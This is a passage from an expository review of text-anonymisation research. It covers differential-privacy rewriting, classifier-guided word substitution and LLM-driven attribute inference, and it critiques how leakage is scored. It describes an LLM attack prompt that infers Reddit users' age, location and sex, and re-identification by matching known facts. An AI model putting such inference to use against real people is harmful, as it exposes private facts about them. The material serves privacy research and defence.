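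The protection made the text much less fluent, though. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and fluent prose scores low. For the news articles it was 24 originally, 27 after PrivFill, and 309 and 6,856 after PrivFillDP at the larger and smaller budgets. At the larger budget, using a smaller model without noise protected the Yelp reviews almost as well as adding noise. The adaptive attacker scored 62.3 against PrivFill with the smaller Flan-T5-base and 61.0 against PrivFillDP, and the smaller model's news articles had a perplexity of 31. On Enron the noisy version still protected better, at 11.5 against 15.8.

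The stated budgets are also doubtful. Meisenbacher and colleagues write that they rescaled the model's scores to lie between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, which they equate with ε = 2, the best of the model's roughly 32,000 tokens would then be at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. The output would be close to a random string of tokens, and no classifier could sort it by topic with a score of 96.6. The model probably sampled from the unscaled scores. They measured a range of 103 for those scores, which gives an ε of 206 per token, far too large to limit an attacker.

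If so, the protection came from the randomness, not the guarantee. Anyone could then get the same effect by raising a model's temperature, without claiming differential privacy. Meisenbacher and colleagues take a similar view of large privacy budgets in general, writing that striving for such weak guarantees "only serves to achieve DP in name".

Their summary measure, relative gain, does not show which version better balances usefulness against attack success. It is the measure of that balance described earlier, with both scores corrected for guessing. On Yelp, they compare a sentiment score of 95.0 on the original reviews with a guessing level of 96.7, which they calculated with a different kind of F1. The corrected score for the original reviews is therefore negative, and a method scores higher when it loses more of the sentiment. DP-Prompt gets the best result, about 2.1, although a classifier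 trained on its output did no better than always answering "positive".

Static attacks alone would also have been misleading on Yelp. They scored 24.9 against PrivFill built on another model, BART-large, without noise, and 25.3 against PrivFillDP at the smaller budget, so the two looked equally safe. The adaptive attacker scored 70.8 against PrivFill and 35.8 against PrivFillDP. Most of the evidence for SEAMS comes from static attacks, so it could hide a similar gap.

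A stronger argument for formal noise is that a small ε would also protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, while attack results for SEAMS or AAST can't establish such protection. But an ε of 206 per token is too large to provide it, so a university choosing between PrivFill and PrivFillDP at that setting would have to rely on attack results for both.

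## Inferring gender, age and other private facts from rewritten text

Even if nobody can tell which student wrote a forum post, readers may still learn from it that she is a woman, grew up in Turkey or has lost her job. Unlike author identification, attribute inference works on people whose other writing the attacker has never seen, because the attacker needs at most some writing by other people whose gender or age is known. The clues lie in content as much as in style. A remark about "my husband" can reveal more than hundreds of function words, and a rewriting method that removes every stylistic habit may still keep that remark.

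Most attributes have only a few possible values, so the chance level is high. Suppose women wrote 580 of 1,000 reviews. An attacker who always answers "woman" is right 58% of the time without reading anything. One who scores 60% gets only 20 more reviews right, which could easily be luck in a sample this size. If the attacker scored 70% before the reviews were rewritten, roughly as in the Trustpilot gender results described earlier, the fall to 60% removes ten of the twelve percentage points above chance.

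Accuracy close to chance can also hide leakage. Another attacker might correctly label 300 of the 420 men and 300 of the 580 women, which is again 60% accuracy. When this attacker answers "woman", the answer is right 71% of the time, well above the 58% expected from the share of women alone.

The differential privacy limit derived earlier for authors also applies to attributes, because the texts that women might write are again a weighted mix of possible inputs. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 58% sure that a woman wrote a review can become at most 79% sure. At ε = 10, the limit is over 99.9%.

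### Changing the words a classifier relies on

Faustini, Tonni and colleagues (2025), in *IDT*, try to hide one chosen attribute with as few changes as possible. Their method has no formal guarantee. It trains two classifiers, one for the private attribute and one for something readers need, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and scores how much each word contributes to each prediction. It then takes the words that matter to the private prediction but not to the useful one, and tries replacing them with similar words of the same part of speech, first one at a time and then several together. It keeps the version that its own private-attribute classifier most confidently gets wrong.

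One Trustpilot review begins "The flowers my sister received were presented beautifully". A classifier gave a 97% probability that a woman wrote it. After IDT changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush", the classifier gave a 99% probability that a man wrote it. The review is still positive, but it now contains a false statement about the writer's family.

To test IDT, Faustini and colleagues trained separate target classifiers on other texts from the same collections. A rewrite succeeds if it changes the target's prediction of the private attribute but not of the useful one. They counted only texts for which the target had originally predicted both attributes correctly. The table gives IDT's success rate against two kinds of target. IDT's own classifiers were built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, so the GPT-2 target tests whether the protection also works against a different model.

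| Private attribute | Classes | Target's accuracy on originals (RoBERTa) | IDT's success against RoBERTa | IDT's success against GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of Trustpilot reviewer | 5 | 53.8% | 61.7% | 39.5% |
| Gender of Trustpilot reviewer | 2 | 73.0% | 45.4% | 26.2% |
| Age group of Trustpilot reviewer | 2 | 78.6% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Native language of English learner | 11 | 37.7% | 44.9% | 42.1% |
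| Old or modern style, Shakespeare | 2 | 85.2% | 68.1% | 40.2% |

Against RoBERTa, IDT beat all nine alternatives on four of the five tasks. On the gender task, Presidio, a Microsoft tool that removes names and contact details, succeeded less than 10% of the time, and CusText at ε = 10 succeeded 23% of the time. On the native-language task, asking ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to rewrite the sentences succeeded 80% of the time, probably because rewriting removes the learners' mistakes.

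Even so, the RoBERTa classifier identified the gender of more than half of the reviewers it had classified correctly before the rewriting. The protection also depended on the attacker's model. IDT's success at hiding gender fell to 26% against GPT-2, so its rewrites partly relied on weaknesses specific to one kind of classifier.

Faustini and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to infer the attributes, and concluded that IDT hides them from ChatGPT. Its accuracy on gender was 67% on the original test set and 58% on the rewrites. On native language it was 19% on the originals and 21% on the rewrites, which doesn't suggest any protection. The comparison is rough because the rewrites came only from texts that the target had classified correctly.

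Some of the other scores are below chance. ChatGPT named the right country for only 6% of the rewritten reviews, although random guessing among five countries would get 20%. It recognised the style of 39% of the Shakespeare sentences, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 61% of the time. The rewrites had misled ChatGPT without necessarily removing the evidence. All these attackers were static, and a classifier trained on IDT's output might learn to recognise its substitutions. Faustini and colleagues themselves call for tests against more varied attackers.

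### An attacker that reasons about the text

A large language model can infer an author's attributes without labelled examples. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who writes that they walked by to see "this left shark thing" live after their final exams. The text contains no place name for a tool to remove, but a model that knows the left shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show in Glendale can infer where the author lived.

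The attack is a single prompt. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that tells the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. The model receives a person's Reddit comments, reasons step by step about their content and language, and gives its three best guesses.

Staab and colleagues used this attacker to build a defence. In each round, one language model tries to infer the author's attributes from the current text. A second model receives those inferences and edits the passages that led to them. The process stops when the first model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

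The test used real comments by 426 Reddit users, from which GPT-4 inferred eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time on the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked names, places, dates and similar items. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of the new method and 41.6% after five. Five rounds of editing by the same model without the feedback protected users less than two rounds with it.

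These averages combine attributes with very different chance levels. A random guess at a person's sex is right about half the time, but a random guess at their city is almost never right. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases, down from 24.6% with Azure, but it still named the right country in 46.1%. Many users of an English-language site live in a few countries, so GPT-4 may have guessed some of those countries correctly without any clues from the text.

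Staab and colleagues also describe a comment about shades of lipstick. The anonymiser removed every mention of the author being female, but GPT-4 still guessed her gender correctly from the topic. They are unsure whether to count gender as anonymised here, since the guess rests on a stereotype. But if most people who write about wearing lipstick are women, the topic is evidence of the author's gender. A fair test would subtract only guesses that the attacker would make about any comment.

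### When the attacker has shaped the defence

GPT-4 both guided the anonymiser and tested its output. The anonymiser removes the clues that GPT-4 detects, so a clue that GPT-4 misses stays in the text and also goes undetected in the final test. As the anonymiser gets better at removing the clues GPT-4 detects, GPT-4's failure to infer private facts becomes weaker evidence that other attackers would fail.

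Staab and colleagues checked for this bias by repeating the final attack with other models. The results from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus closely matched GPT-4's for the first four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4 overrated its own anonymisation by about 4%. The bias was small in this test, but these models were of similar ability. Two weaker models clearly underestimated the leakage, and a model stronger than any of those tested could find clues they all missed.

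A later method, *GRASP* (2026), makes the dependence closer by training one model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge whether the rewrite is still useful. Such a model could have the same blind spot in all three tasks, and only a test with an independent attacker would expose it.

In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) use an attack more narrowly, to choose replacements for individual phrases. Their method, INTACT, starts from a document with the identifying phrases already marked. For most phrases, a small language model, Mistral 7B, proposes five replacements that are true but less specific, and ranks them from most to least informative. The same model then gets five guesses at the original phrase from each replacement and the rest of the document. INTACT uses the most informative replacement for which all five guesses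 fail. In their example, Mistral could not recover "Catholic" from "Monotheist", so INTACT could use "Monotheist".

On court judgments, Mistral could not infer the original phrase from the first candidate for 53% of the phrases. For about 22%, it could infer the original from all five candidates, so INTACT used a label such as "LOCATION" instead. For the final test, Pilán and colleagues used a different attacker, a classifier trained on other passages from 2,536 judgments, which tried to match each sanitised text to the right person. It succeeded about 10% of the time, less than one percentage point more often than when the phrases were deleted, which is good evidence that INTACT's replacements add little risk. But random guessing would succeed only 0.04% of the time, so the classifier must have identified many of these people from the unmarked text, which neither method changed.

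### Misleading an attacker is not the same as hiding the fact

In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) audited how researchers score such attacks. They kept the rewritten texts fixed and varied only the evaluation. The texts were 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions, 144 court judgments and 281 synthetic social media posts. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, answered multiple-choice questions about a person's sex, occupation or relationships.

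Their score corrects for chance. Let π be the probability that the model gives the true answer without seeing the text, and p the probability after reading it. The leakage is

(p − π) / (1 − π),

with negative values set to zero. If π is 0.5 and reading the text raises the probability to 0.8, the leakage is 0.6. If reading lowers it to 0.2, the leakage is zero, the same as if the text had told the model nothing.

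To show what is wrong with this, Duong and colleagues built a deliberately bad editor called SWAP. Where a comparable editor deletes a word that reveals someone's sex, SWAP replaces it with its opposite, such as "she" for "he" or "husband" for "wife". On the patient descriptions, SWAP had the lowest leakage of the eight versions compared, at 0.536, against 0.659 for deletion. It also looked best when they scored privacy by the attacker's accuracy. But anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini about the swap, the average probability it gave to the person's true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769.

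A measure called AUC detects the problem without knowledge of the rule. It is the probability that, given a man and a woman chosen at random from the patients, the attacker rates the man as more likely to be male. A value of 0.5 means the attacker cannot tell men from women, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction means the text can be used to tell them apart. SWAP's AUC was 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82. Ranked from closest to 0.5 to farthest, SWAP was sixth of the eight and deletion, at 0.74, was fifth.

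IDT's success rate has the same weakness, since it counts turning "sister" into "wife" as a success if the classifier then predicts "man". IDT chooses its words case by case, so it would be harder to reverse than SWAP, but the below-chance scores are a reason to check whether it can be reversed.

In the audit, INTACT's output was slightly more revealing than an ordinary de-identified version, with an AUC of 0.955 against 0.888. This does not contradict the earlier test, because INTACT checks whether an attacker can guess a marked phrase, and a patient's sex is usually obvious from pronouns that it leaves unchanged.

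### Which attacker, and which person?

SWAP is an artificial case, so Duong and colleagues also compared ordinary rewrites in pairs. For each pair, they either judged that one text leaked less than the other or found no statistically detectable difference. Switching the attacker to a different family of models changed 124 of the 504 verdicts. Only five of these changes reversed which text leaked less. In the other 119, a difference became detectable or stopped being detectable.

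One reversal was between deleting revealing words in court judgments and replacing them with neutral ones such as "they". Results from two of the three model families favoured replacement, and results from the third favoured deletion. The differences were all small, at most 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 144 judgments, the audit could miss real differences of up to 0.09, so a finding of "no difference" there is weak evidence that none exists. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the answers treated as correct for the patient descriptions, which may give it an advantage as an attacker.

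Rankings can be stable even when single comparisons are not. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranked 19 combinations of anonymisation method and language model, including DP-Prompt and the anonymiser of Staab and colleagues. Three different attackers produced almost the same ranking. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but all three attackers could still underestimate the leakage.

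Oh and colleagues are mainly concerned that a text often exposes people other than its author. They annotated 675 documents mentioning 1,712 people, and had the attacker infer facts about each person separately. For example, if a judgment reveals eight facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and an attacker can still infer two about each after anonymisation, then 60% of all the facts are protected. The average per person is 37.5%, because 75% of the applicant's facts stay private and none of the witness's do. When tools masked over 90% of the identifying phrases, this per-person average was sometimes as low as 33%. Methods that focus on one person left the others substantially more exposed.

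An attacker that confuses the people in a text can make a revealing text look safe. In the court judgments, GPT-4o-mini inferred the sex of the first-named person almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. For everyone else the AUC was 0.32, because the model tended to answer with the first-named person's sex. Pooling the two groups gave 0.53, which looks like near-perfect privacy. Duong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the first-named person separately, along with every attacker tried and whether each had access to the editing rule.

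### Facts that survive and what outsiders already know

The attackers so far had only the text and general knowledge. A colleague or neighbour may also know a few facts about the person, and can use them to find that person's record and read the rest. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) simulates this on patient descriptions from the same kind of exam questions and on chatbot conversations. The attacker gets three reworded facts from an original record and searches the sanitised collection for the record that best matches them. A language model then compares that record with the original, fact by fact, and scores how much of the information is still there.

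The table gives the results for the patient descriptions. The last column shows how often a language model answered the exam question correctly using the sanitised description.

| Released version | Right record found | Information left | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure, identifiers removed | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Anonymiser of Staab and colleagues, three rounds | 54% | 47% | 62% |
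| Synthetic text, differential privacy at ε = 1,024 | does not apply | 10% | 42% |
| No description | does not apply | does not apply | 44% |

The paper's headline figure is 74% for Azure. The untouched text scores only 85%, because the attacker sometimes finds the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. The three known facts alone reveal about 20% of a record. Azure therefore removed 11 of the 65 points that the attacker could have gained. This is poor protection, although exam questions contain few names for such a tool to remove. The score also counts every fact equally, so a normal lung examination weighs as much as a history of drug use.

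The attacker's success depends heavily on which three facts they know. Against the anonymiser of Staab and colleagues, an attacker who knew the last three facts in a description, often laboratory results, found the right record 64% of the time. An attacker who knew the first three, typically age, sex and the main complaint, found it 39% of the time. A neighbour or other acquaintance is more likely to know the first three, so the risk from them is probably closer to 39%. The 64% figure applies better to someone with access to other medical files.

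Xin and colleagues generated the synthetic descriptions with GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on the private ones with differential privacy. The synthetic descriptions leaked very little, but exam accuracy was slightly worse with them than with no description. Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 1,024 to ε = 3 lowered the information left only from 10% to 8%. A guarantee at ε = 1,024 rules out almost nothing, so most of the measured protection must have come about because the noisy training reproduced the patients' details badly. Without the noise, exam accuracy with GPT-2's descriptions was 61%, but 48% of the information was left.
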